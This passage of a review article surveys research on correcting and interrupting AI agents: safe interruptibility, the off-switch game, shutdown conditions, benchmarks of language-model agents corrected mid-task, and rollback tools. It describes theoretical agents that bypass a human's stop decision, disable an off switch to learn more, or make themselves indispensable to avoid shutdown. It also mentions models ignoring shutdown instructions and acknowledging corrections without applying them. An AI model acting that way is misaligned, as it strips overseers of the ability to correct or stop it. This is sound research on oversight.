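Such tables grow quickly with the number of agents, so many systems use independent learners, which record only their own actions. For these learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues give a counterexample. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and plays 0 only when it explores at random, say on 10% of steps. If an operator forces it to play 1 on half of all steps, it plays 0 on only 5%. The first agent then earns half as much on average from playing 0, and its own records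 don't show the cause.

The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent in the group is interrupted, and to delete the interrupted steps before any agent learns from them. In the example, the second agent again plays 0 in 10% of the remaining steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this remedy restores dynamic safe interruptibility.

Their proof requires that the chance of an interruption at a given step doesn't depend on how that step turns out. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An operator interrupts whenever the agent enters a certain state, and the designers delete the whole episode, so the agent never enters that state in the remaining data. The action that can lead there now looks better than it is, so the agent chooses it and makes interruptions more likely. People usually correct an agent because they have seen a bad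 result, so a developer who discards every corrected task risks the same bias.

### Instructions that interrupt a longer action

In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) study a case closer to a revised instruction. Their robots carry out multi-step actions, such as fetching a tool, and a person can interrupt at any point with a new instruction. The robots must learn to follow these instructions without getting worse at their ordinary task.

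The simplest method is to let the current instruction determine the rewards. But then the value of an action also depends on what happens after the instruction changes. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for its latest step, and then a new instruction arrives that lowers its expected future reward from 10 to 2. With no discounting (γ = 1), the standard update values the step at 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 1 + 10 = 11, only because of when the instruction arrived.

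Lin and colleagues' method, called MAVIC, corrects the reward whenever the instruction changes:

corrected reward = reward + γ × (value of continuing under the old instruction − value under the new instruction)

In the example, the correction adds 8, which raises the reward to 9. The update then gives the step a value of 9 + 2 = 11, as if the robot had continued. The correction has the same form as the compensation in utility indifference, but Lin and colleagues use it to stop one instruction from distorting what the robots learn about another.

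They tested MAVIC in three simulated environments: a kitchen with three agents, a box-pushing task with two robots, and a warehouse where three robots bring tools to workers. They compared it with the simple method, with robots that trained on one instruction per episode, and with robots that never received instructions. The table shows each method's average reward on the ordinary task, followed by the share of instructions it obeyed.

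| Environment | No instructions | MAVIC | Simple method | One instruction per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 152 | 122, 99% | 4, 93% | 104, 99% |
| Box pushing | 290 | 288, 99% | 271, 5% | 268, 6% |
| Warehouse | 474 | 439, 93% | 359, 92% | 454, 86% |

In the kitchen, agents lost points for using the left cutting board after a person had forbidden it. With the simple method, they learned to avoid the board even when nobody had, and never completed the dishes. In the box-pushing task, some instructions required giving up a reward of 300 for the large box, and robots trained by either of the other methods mostly ignored those instructions.

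Lin and colleagues write that MAVIC eliminates the trade-off between obedience and performance. The box-pushing results support this, but in the kitchen MAVIC earned about a fifth less than agents that never received instructions. In the warehouse, training on one instruction per episode gave a higher ordinary reward, although obedience varied widely between training runs.

One version of MAVIC removed the value of the new instruction without restoring the value of continuing the original work. In the warehouse, it earned about the same reward as the full method when there were no interruptions. With interruptions, it completed only 4.4% of episodes, compared with 96.9% for the full method. Robots apparently need to learn the value of continuing their original work if they are to resume it after an interruption.

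Lin and colleagues want to prevent robots from changing their behaviour in anticipation of instructions. Preventing this makes sense if a robot would otherwise needlessly avoid a cutting board, but it also removes a reason for an agent to choose a cancellable room in case the date changes.

### The off-switch game

Indifference makes a correction neutral for the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a reason to value correction. In the game, a robot tries to maximise what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows the action's value better than the robot does, so her decision gives the robot useful information.

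Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

- If it acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it asks a human who always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is worth 6 more than the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a human never makes the robot worse off, and that it helps if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

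The advantage of asking shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, so the robot prefers to switch itself off once e exceeds about 43%. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, it expects 7 from acting at once and 9 − 11e from asking, so it bypasses her once e exceeds about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler in a self-driving car, where bypassing the human may be right. They model human error by assuming that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

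The robot may be wrongly certain that the action is worth +10. It then expects no benefit from asking, and even a small chance of human error makes acting at once look better. This makes the robot hardest to correct when it most needs it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes it less useful.

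They point out another limit of their model, in which the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision. If it had another way to learn about them, it might gain by disabling the switch, gathering that information, and then deciding for itself.

### When the stop order is the mistake

Switching off is worth 0 in this game because the robot hasn't started yet. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. But stopping partway through a task can do harm, for example when only half the invitations have been sent.

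The next table adds a loss c from stopping halfway (author's calculation; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider this case). Finishing is still worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The table compares a human who takes this loss into account with one who assumes there is none, and so always stops the agent when finishing would be harmful.

| Cost of stopping | Continue without asking | Stop without asking | Ask a human who knows the cost | Ask a human who assumes it is zero |
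|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | −2 | −25 | −2 | −4 |

When stopping loses 5 and finishing a bad action loses 20, both humans give the right order. When stopping loses 25, it is worse than finishing even a bad action. The informed human then lets the agent continue, while the other correctly judges the action to be bad but mistakenly orders a stop, which raises the loss from 20 to 25.

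This doesn't mean the agent should ignore her, since it may be wrong about the loss from stopping or about the action. If it tells her how large the loss would be before she decides, and she believes it, the expected result improves from −4 to −2. Better still, before it started, it could have prepared a way to stop with little loss.

### Conditions for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the harm from stopping in their conditions for a safe shutdown. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three of them:

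- Obedience: the agent always shuts down when the human requests it, and so do any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- Caution: the human's expected utility after a shutdown is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

An agent provably has non-negative expected value for the human if three conditions hold: she requests a stop whenever one is necessary, the agent obeys, and always shutting down would be no worse than neutral for her on average (caution). Whenever she requests a stop, necessary or not, she gets the same result as if the agent always shut down. When she doesn't request one, no stop is necessary, so letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. On average, then, the agent does at least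 as well as one that always shuts down, so its expected value is non-negative too.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human need not stop it if stopping would hurt her more. Caution is also the condition that fails in the example above. Vigilance allows unnecessary stops, so a human who orders a stop that causes a loss of 25 still counts as vigilant. But even a loss of 5 violates caution if zero represents the situation before the agent began. To satisfy caution, the agent must either arrange in advance for a harmless stop or have already done enough good to outweigh the harm.

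However, the caution condition only has to hold on average. An agent would meet it if stopping were worth +1 in nine situations out of ten and −5 in the tenth. A principal who needs to be able to stop the agent at any moment would want a stricter condition that holds in every situation.

Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that disobeys but correctly works out when the human would want it to stop. If it is also cautious, this agent is beneficial too. But if the human changes her mind and wants it to obey, it obstructs her. They prove that the agent's obedience and the human's vigilance are together equivalent to the agent not obstructing her when her wishes change, provided that she remains vigilant. This is a reason for an agent to report that a stop order looks mistaken and still carry it out.

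No earlier method guarantees all three conditions. Utility indifference meets a weaker version under several assumptions, including that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. Causal indifference, a later variant, has the agent plan for two hypothetical cases, with and without a stop order, and ignore its influence on which occurs. This gives it a reason to keep the correction channel working, but not to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt's version penalizes the agent only for failing to shut down, not for leaving a mess, so they have to assume caution separately.

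Their algorithm maximises the agent's reward subject to the three conditions. Checking vigilance and caution directly would require knowing the human's true preferences, and an agent that knew those would have little need for instructions. They acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

### Effects already in the world

These models mostly describe how an agent chooses before or during a correction, with little about what it should do with the results of its earlier work. Soares and colleagues assume that someone can define proper shutdown, then admit that this is difficult. If an agent is constructing a building when the order comes, an immediate halt could endanger people near the machinery, while taking down what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. Carey and Everitt raise the same problem for a system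 that controls an electricity network. They suggest that shutdown should end the agent's influence and return control to the user responsibly, but they don't specify how in their model.

The theory for several learners excludes irreversible actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that agents can get from any state to any other in finite time, and their agents must try every action in every state repeatedly. MAVIC doesn't need this assumption, but its tests measure obedience and reward, not the aftereffects of interrupted actions. In MAVIC, a new instruction also reaches all the robots at once and ends whatever they are doing, so none keeps following the old one.

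A revision can also be a mistake if the principal doesn't know what the agent has already done. In the event example, a principal who values the move to the 19th at 200 might order it without knowing that the deposit has raised its cost from 110 to 320. An indifferent agent has no incentive either to hide the deposit from her or to tell her about it.

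## Experiments in which language models are corrected mid-task

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a language model may overlook a correction, misread it, or acknowledge it and carry on as before. Zou and colleagues corrected agents in the middle of tasks on websites. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed mathematics and programming problems while models were working on them. Zhai and colleagues corrected agents that had just taken an action with outside effects. In the event example, Zou's agents would still be reading the guest list, Wu's models would still be thinking about the invitation, and Zhai's agents would have just sent it.

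### Correcting web agents

Zou and colleagues' benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, a shop and a system for managing a shop's content. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed request and a message correcting it. The request omits a detail (addition), contains an incorrect one (revision) or includes an extra one (retraction). The researchers reviewed every message by hand. The request and message together had to mean the same as the original task, and the request alone had to lead to a different answer.

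The agent first carried out the flawed request to the end so the researchers could count its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the correcting message after 60% of the actions, and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message came after the sixth. As a baseline, they scored the uncorrected run against the corrected request.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with the correction (author's calculation from Zou and colleagues' case counts). Zou and colleagues swap two labels in their captions for revision and retraction, so the table uses the reading that agrees with the success rates in their text. They also give two different names for the Qwen3 model.

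| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Every model used the corrections to some extent, and most of the improvement came quickly. After an addition, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Haiku 4.5 from about 33% to 38%. An agent that hasn't acted on a correction after ten actions rarely does so later.

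It is less clear how much receiving the correction late hurt the agents' performance. Each model's final success rate is nearly the same for all three kinds of correction, and all three lead to the same final task. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from the difficulty of the websites. Comparison with the baseline can't confirm this, because the uncorrected agents never learn what the user wants. Testing it would require giving agents the complete request from the start.

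The baseline also casts some doubt on the retraction tasks. Opus 4.5 completed 30% of them without the message that was supposed to be necessary. Either some of the superfluous conditions did not affect the answer, or the agent disregarded them.

### Costs, repetition and timing

Zou and colleagues counted the actions each model took and the output tokens, or word fragments, it wrote. After an addition, the number of actions changed by less than one on average, but Haiku 4.5 wrote 44% more text than in the uncorrected runs, Sonnet 4.5 22% more and Opus 4.5 8% more. For Haiku 4.5, over 90% of the extra text came from tasks in which it deliberated longer after the correction but failed both with and without it.

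Revisions and retractions often saved work. Opus 4.5 took 4.4 fewer actions with a revision than without one, and 8.1 fewer with a retraction, probably because an uncorrected agent keeps searching for something that doesn't exist. These savings are relative to an agent that pursues the wrong request, so they don't show that a late correction takes less work than a correct first instruction.

In another test, the researchers split the missing information among up to three messages of different kinds. Opus 4.5 completed 5% of the tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Zou and colleagues conclude that further interruptions generally help, but this follows largely from the design, since an agent that has received only one or two messages still lacks information it needs. They also interpret DeepSeek-V3.1's decline from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message, a difference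 of one task, as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

Comparing three messages with one is more informative, since both end in the same 165 tasks. Opus 4.5 did worse with three messages (42%) than with one (52–55%), while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did about equally well with either. The comparison is rough because the initial requests in the three-message test contained more errors.

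The evidence on timing is weak. Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tasks when the message arrived 20% of the way through and 57% when it arrived 80% of the way through. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues infer that larger models handle late corrections well and smaller models handle them badly. However, their table lists identical figures for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions, including those for individual websites. That looks like a copying error, so the claim about smaller models needs checking.

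### Accepting a correction without applying it

Zou and colleagues describe a typical failure. A user asks an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent has entered a starting point in central Pittsburgh and requested a route, the user adds that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in the same city. An unsuccessful agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the form and report the times for the old route. A successful agent changes the starting point and has the website recalculate the route before answering.

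The unsuccessful agent has updated its context but not the page it is working from. Zou and colleagues report this pattern even in capable models but don't count how often it occurs. The first route is now useless, but the agent can replace it without harming anyone, so even this example tests whether an agent adopts a correction rather than whether it can undo its earlier actions.

### Changing a problem while a model is reasoning

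A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Wu and colleagues studied what happens when new information arrives during that working. They used school arithmetic, harder mathematics, problems from AIME (a competition for American secondary-school students) and programming exercises. GPT-5 altered the conditions of each problem and wrote a correction that restored the original, and the researchers checked every example. In one programming exercise, the altered version lets a jury award scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction raises the minimum to 1.

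The researchers let a model finish its reasoning once, cut the text off at a point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the correction and let the model continue. The model had taken no outside action, so it could disregard everything it had written without having to compensate anyone. The main tests used the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

Accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, and it generally fell further the later the correction came. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after a correction at the 30% point to what they call self-doubt, in which the model notices that the correction contradicts the original problem, doubts the correction, and continues with its old reasoning. This happened even though the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, included a notice that the user might send updates.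 GPT-OSS-20B showed little self-doubt. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels agreed with human judgement in 88% of a sample of 50.

After the correction, the researchers inserted a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on AIME and the programming exercises, where Qwen3-8B in particular remained fragile. A paraphrase of the sentence also worked, which suggests that the assurance about the source mattered more than the exact wording. But the models hadn't verified anything, and anyone able to insert text into the reasoning could add the same assurance to a false correction.

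With the added sentence, a corrected model usually wrote less in total than if it had started over. For GPT-OSS-20B on programming exercises, the total never exceeded 110% of the length without a correction, and accuracy stayed about the same wherever the interruption came. Continuing from earlier work can therefore be worthwhile if the model follows the correction.

The very small Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its accuracy even on easier problems, where the 8B and 32B versions responded properly to corrections. On the harder AIME problems, the larger versions lost accuracy too.

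### Telling a model to hurry or stop

Wu and colleagues also interrupted the models without changing the problem. When they asked for a faster answer, accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on harder ones. The main failure was what they call panic, in which the model breaks off its reasoning almost at once and gives an unfinished answer. They count a case as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining text allowance before it stops reasoning. The table shows how often this happened with GPT-OSS-20B, depending on how far it had got when it was interrupted.

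| Point of interruption | AIME | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

On AIME problems, a request to hurry is most likely to cause panic in the first third of the reasoning, when the model has the most left to work out, whereas a changed condition does the most damage near the end, when the model has the most to reconsider. It is therefore better to wait a little before asking for a quick answer, but to report a mistake immediately. Panic was more frequent in GPT-OSS-120B than in the smaller 20B version (52.8% against 30.7%).

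The researchers also cut off the reasoning section to force the model to answer. Accuracy was usually higher when they did this later. But after an early cut-off on hard problems, answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual, because the model went on reasoning inside the answer. In programming exercises, it did so in the code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. A designer who counts only the text in the reasoning section would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reasoning.

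Each test was a single problem with one correction, and the models used no tools. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models, because the providers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Instead, they switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and told it to write its working in the answer. All three failures appeared in this setup too, but the model was much weaker than in normal use.

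### Correcting an agent that has already acted

Zhai and colleagues' StreamBench is the only one of the three experiments in which the agent has something to undo. Its three tasks are planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps and uses simulated tools. As soon as the agent takes its first compensable or irreversible action, the system sends a correction that conflicts with that action. For example, after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue.

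The agent in the main runs was DeepSeek-V3. A second DeepSeek model rated the result from 1 to 5, based on the agent's report and on the simulated emails, bookings and payments. The 1,008 runs divide equally among seven ways of responding. The table shows averages for the five in the main comparison, including an ideal case in which the agent knows the correction from the start.

| Response | Quality (1–5) | Wasted actions | Undoing or compensating actions | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
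|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Restart from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Add the correction and continue | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

Rollback and restarting produced results of similar quality. In a slightly larger set of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.27 to 0.05. Rollback scored 0.33 points higher (0.13 to 0.52) than merely adding the correction. No response came close to the ideal case, and this gap shows the loss of quality from a late correction in a way that InterruptBench cannot.

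Rollback discarded about ten fewer actions than restarting, but saved only 2.6 steps in total and used 17% more tokens. Restarting may use fewer tokens partly because the agent then has less text to read at each step. The token count also includes the check for conflicts and the final rating. In these runs, restarting would have been the better choice for an operator who pays by the token and whose actions are easy to repeat, but rollback is better if every discarded action is a cancelled booking.

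### How the design affects the waste figures

The 14.6-fold gap in wasted actions depends heavily on when the correction arrives. In the main runs, the correction comes immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicts that action. Rolling back to the earliest conflict therefore discards little more than one action, while restarting also discards all the actions before the conflict.

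In further runs, Zhai and colleagues replaced the language model with a script and varied when the correction arrived. When it came before any compensable action, neither rollback nor restarting wasted any actions. At three successively later points, rollback wasted 0.49, 1.28 and 2.10 actions, while restarting wasted 5.33, 6.67 and 7.67. Rollback still wasted less at the last point, but the ratio had fallen to under four.

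The waste figures for restarting may also include actions taken after the correction. Zhai and colleagues define wasted actions as those taken before the correction and later discarded. In their worked example, the restarting agent discards nine such actions, but they record a waste of 17.

One of the two responses outside the main table goes back to the first compensable action whether or not that action conflicts with the correction. The experiment is designed so that this action always conflicts, so the response should nearly always go back to the same point as the rollback rule. It wasted almost the same number of actions (0.74), but its quality rating was 2.90, which is 0.17 lower. Chance is at least as likely to explain this difference as unnecessary rollback, the explanation Zhai and colleagues give, because the design should make unnecessary rollback rare. Several of the differences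 between the other responses are no larger, so they could also be due to chance.

### Which response suits which correction

Zhai and colleagues also give the quality ratings for each type of correction. In the terms used here, a substitution is a revision and a cancellation is a retraction.

| Response | Addition | Restriction | Substitution | Cancellation | Change of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
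| Correct instruction from the start | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.68 | 4.94 | 3.50 |
| Roll back | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.11 |
| Restart | 3.34 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 3.46 | 3.22 |
| Add and continue | 3.63 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| Ignore | 3.19 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 1.07 |

When the correction added a requirement, merely adding the correction did as well as rollback. Even ignoring the correction scored 3.19, so the ratings can't have depended much on the new requirement. When the correction imposed a restriction, such as a budget limit, adding it did badly because the agent had already broken the new limit and didn't fix that.

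Restarting scored higher than rollback on every type of correction except additions, and the difference was largest for cancellations (3.46 against 2.94). Only the agent that knew about the cancellation from the start handled it easily. The rolled-back agent scored two points lower than that agent, its largest shortfall on any type. This doesn't fit Zhai and colleagues' claim that cancellations are the easiest type for all responses. They explain the claim by saying that cancellations don't conflict with earlier actions, but they designed every correction in the experiment to conflict with one.

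The breakdown by reversibility ratio, the share of tools that are read-only or reversible, is harder to use. Adding the correction does at least as well as rollback at three of the four ratios. But the averages for adding the correction range from 2.78 to 3.70 across the four ratios, and its overall average in the main table is 2.78. The overall average would have to be higher than 2.78 if both tables described the same balanced set of runs.

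Results for other models also weaken the case for rollback. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tested in 60 runs per response, rollback scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the correction (2.08). Restarting scored 2.48 and adding the correction scored 1.88. Haiku 4.5 could do the tasks, since it scored 3.74 when it had the right instruction from the start, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o-mini, rollback scored only 0.03 higher than adding the correction.

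None of the responses explicitly told the agent to repair forward, which took the least work in the event example. An agent that receives the correction and continues may do so unprompted, for instance by sending a second email. Telling it to look for earlier actions that need correcting might raise its score with little extra work, but StreamBench did not test this.

### Why the scores cannot be pooled

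It would be convenient to average the three experiments into a single figure for how well models handle corrections, but they measure different things.

| | Zou and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the correction affects | Plans and the state of a web page | Reasoning in the context | A message, booking or payment |
| When it arrives | After 60% of the actions | After 10–90% of the reasoning | After the first compensable or irreversible action |
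| Score | Share of tasks that pass an automatic check | Share of correct final answers | Average rating by a language model |
| Comparison | Same request, never corrected | Original problem, not interrupted | Correction known from the start |

A rating of 3.07 out of 5 could come from uniformly mediocre results or from a mixture of good and bad ones, so it doesn't correspond to a 61% success rate. A larger difference is better in Zou and colleagues' comparison, which measures how much a correction helps an agent that would otherwise pursue the wrong goal, but worse in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which measures how much accuracy a model loses.

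A model could also do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a model that readily accepts new information will avoid self-doubt but may still leave an old email uncorrected. Haiku 4.5 appears in two of the experiments, and its result in one does little to predict its result in the other. In InterruptBench, a revision raised its success rate from 5% to 37%, but in StreamBench it did no better with rollback than when it ignored the correction.

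None of the three experiments includes a correction that orders the model to stop acting in the outside world. In some other tests, models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions.

### Newer models

By October 2026, most of these models were about a year old or older. The Claude 4.5 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and the three models in Wu and colleagues' main tests date from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which produced all the main StreamBench results, came out in December 2024, and GPT-4o-mini in July 2024. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer models may still fail in the same ways, even if their success rates differ, but that also needs testing.

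Unlike InterruptBench, *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight models performed when given the same final task in a single message and over a conversation in which the user changed some requirements. The models produced fully correct solutions significantly less often after the conversation, even though they hadn't yet acted on the old requirements and so had nothing to undo. In a separate set of cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations came to contain more withdrawn and replaced information. Part of this loss is avoidable. On another set, a system that kept an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467.

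*SWE-Shift* (2026) compares 17 coding agents after a change in the files they are working on. Each agent continues twice from the same saved point, once with the change and once without it, and agents succeed less often with the change. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task, but the change is to the files, not the instruction. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives 12 models 61 programming tasks with new requirements and corrective feedback. It separately scores whether an agent takes up a requirement, completes the repair, and preserves what already worked. These scores distinguish an agent that ignores a correction from one that follows it but breaks something else, which a single success rate would not do.

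*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its tasks, new information comes from subagents, to which the main agent has delegated part of the work, rather than from the user. A subagent's late report may show that earlier work is wrong, or it may itself be out of date. In one task, an old price offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged.

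Half of the score depends on whether the agent makes the necessary changes, keeps valid work, avoids prohibited changes and repeats the relevant checks. The other half depends on the result. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 45.1 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Flash lowest, with 19.2. In tests on three of the models, prepared solutions scored over 96, so the tasks are solvable. The average score was 40.2 when an outdated report arrived late, 29.1 when an authoritative report arrived late, and 8.6 when the agent received a duplicate. These averages include zeros for runs in which the agent finished before the report reached it, so they partly reflect early finishes rather than poor judgement.

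Zeng and colleagues also told three of the models to rebuild their remaining plan after every report while keeping completed work. This raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers didn't check whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so it is unclear whether rebuilding them helps little or the agents didn't follow the instruction.

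## Tests of undoing what an agent has done

An agent that learns of a mistake after acting on it may have to undo finished work, but few researchers have built agents that can. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They found more work on storing and retrieving this information than on repairing it, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability. They surveyed research and don't claim to have covered all of it, so their survey can't show how many deployed agents can roll back.

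Ding and colleagues distinguish between rolling back an agent's memories, the records of its workflow and its effects on the outside world. Suppose an agent has stored the 12th as the date of an event, marked the invitations as sent, and emailed 40 guests. Deleting the stored date restores its memory, and marking the invitations as unsent restores its workflow. Neither changes what the guests have read, and the workflow record is now false because the invitations were sent. Ding and colleagues therefore want every outside effect to remain traceable to the stored information that authorized it, so that whoever corrects the date can find the emails based on it.

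### A register of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi hold that exact restoration requires a full record, the ability to write it back and no outside observers. With these requirements in mind, they classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Their class | Class used here | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Read-only | 333 | Act |
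| R1, restorable | Reversible | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Compensable | 18 | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Compensable if someone can help, otherwise irreversible | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class and 15% in the restorable one. These shares describe worst cases, because a tool is classed by its broadest effect unless a rule covers a narrower use. For example, a tool that can make any change to a database counts as irreversible even if the agent uses it to fix a spelling mistake.

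The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, approving an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of them. These ratings matched the register for 75 tools, or about half. No independent rater took part.

The matches are concentrated at the two ends of the scale (author's calculation from their cross-tabulation). The reviewer's label matched the register's in 58 of 68 cases for tools that the register lists as having no effect or as irreversible, but in only 17 of 80 for the three classes in between. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable, only one kept that label, and most of the others moved to "compensable" or "hard to recover". One reason is that the two sets of labels rest on different assumptions about who might see a change. The scheme is therefore least settled for the actions where an agent would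 need to know whether it can go back.

The protocol lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes, the results differed from the register for 118 of 481 tools. For 61 of those tools, the difference would determine whether an agent had to ask for approval.

### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

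Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery. In one set of tests, they tried three ways to remove an agent's edit from a file, which a second writer had sometimes edited after the agent. Snapshot recovery restores the copy saved before the agent's edit. Conditional recovery does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out what the agent changed, and removes only that.

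| After the agent's edit | Snapshot | Conditional recovery | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

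The researchers used four files that differed only in their characters and line endings, and got the same results with each. In a fourth scenario, the system withheld the agent's edit because it couldn't save a copy first.

Suppose the agent puts the wrong date, the 12th, in the first paragraph of an invitation, and a colleague later adds directions in the third. Snapshot recovery removes the date but also deletes the directions. Conditional recovery keeps the directions but leaves the wrong date until someone deals with it. Only the merge removes the date and keeps the directions. If the colleague has instead changed the line with the date, a person has to decide what to do even when the merge is used.

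A merge compares text without checking what it means. If the colleague's paragraph lists train times for the 12th, the merge keeps it, because the agent didn't write it and it's far from the date in the text. The wrong date is removed from the invitation, but the train times for that date remain. To catch this, a system would need to know that the colleague's edit depended on the agent's, which is the same problem as in selective repair.

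### Exceptions in Git and SQLite

A program's own undo command can fail in similar ways. Git, which developers use to track versions of their code, records each saved version as a commit. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a command called a soft reset undid an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same command restored the files and the history but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. A developer who then committed the files again would lose the recorded link to the second line of work.

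In another test, a contributor added a commit after the agent's. The command to go back one commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this, but it also left the agent's mistaken commit in place.

In SQLite, a small database program, an agent can usually undo the creation of a table by deleting it. When the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table, which is harmless but makes the restoration inexact. A more serious problem arose when someone else had added a row to the table, because deleting the table also deleted that row. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the first and last states would count this as a perfect recovery.

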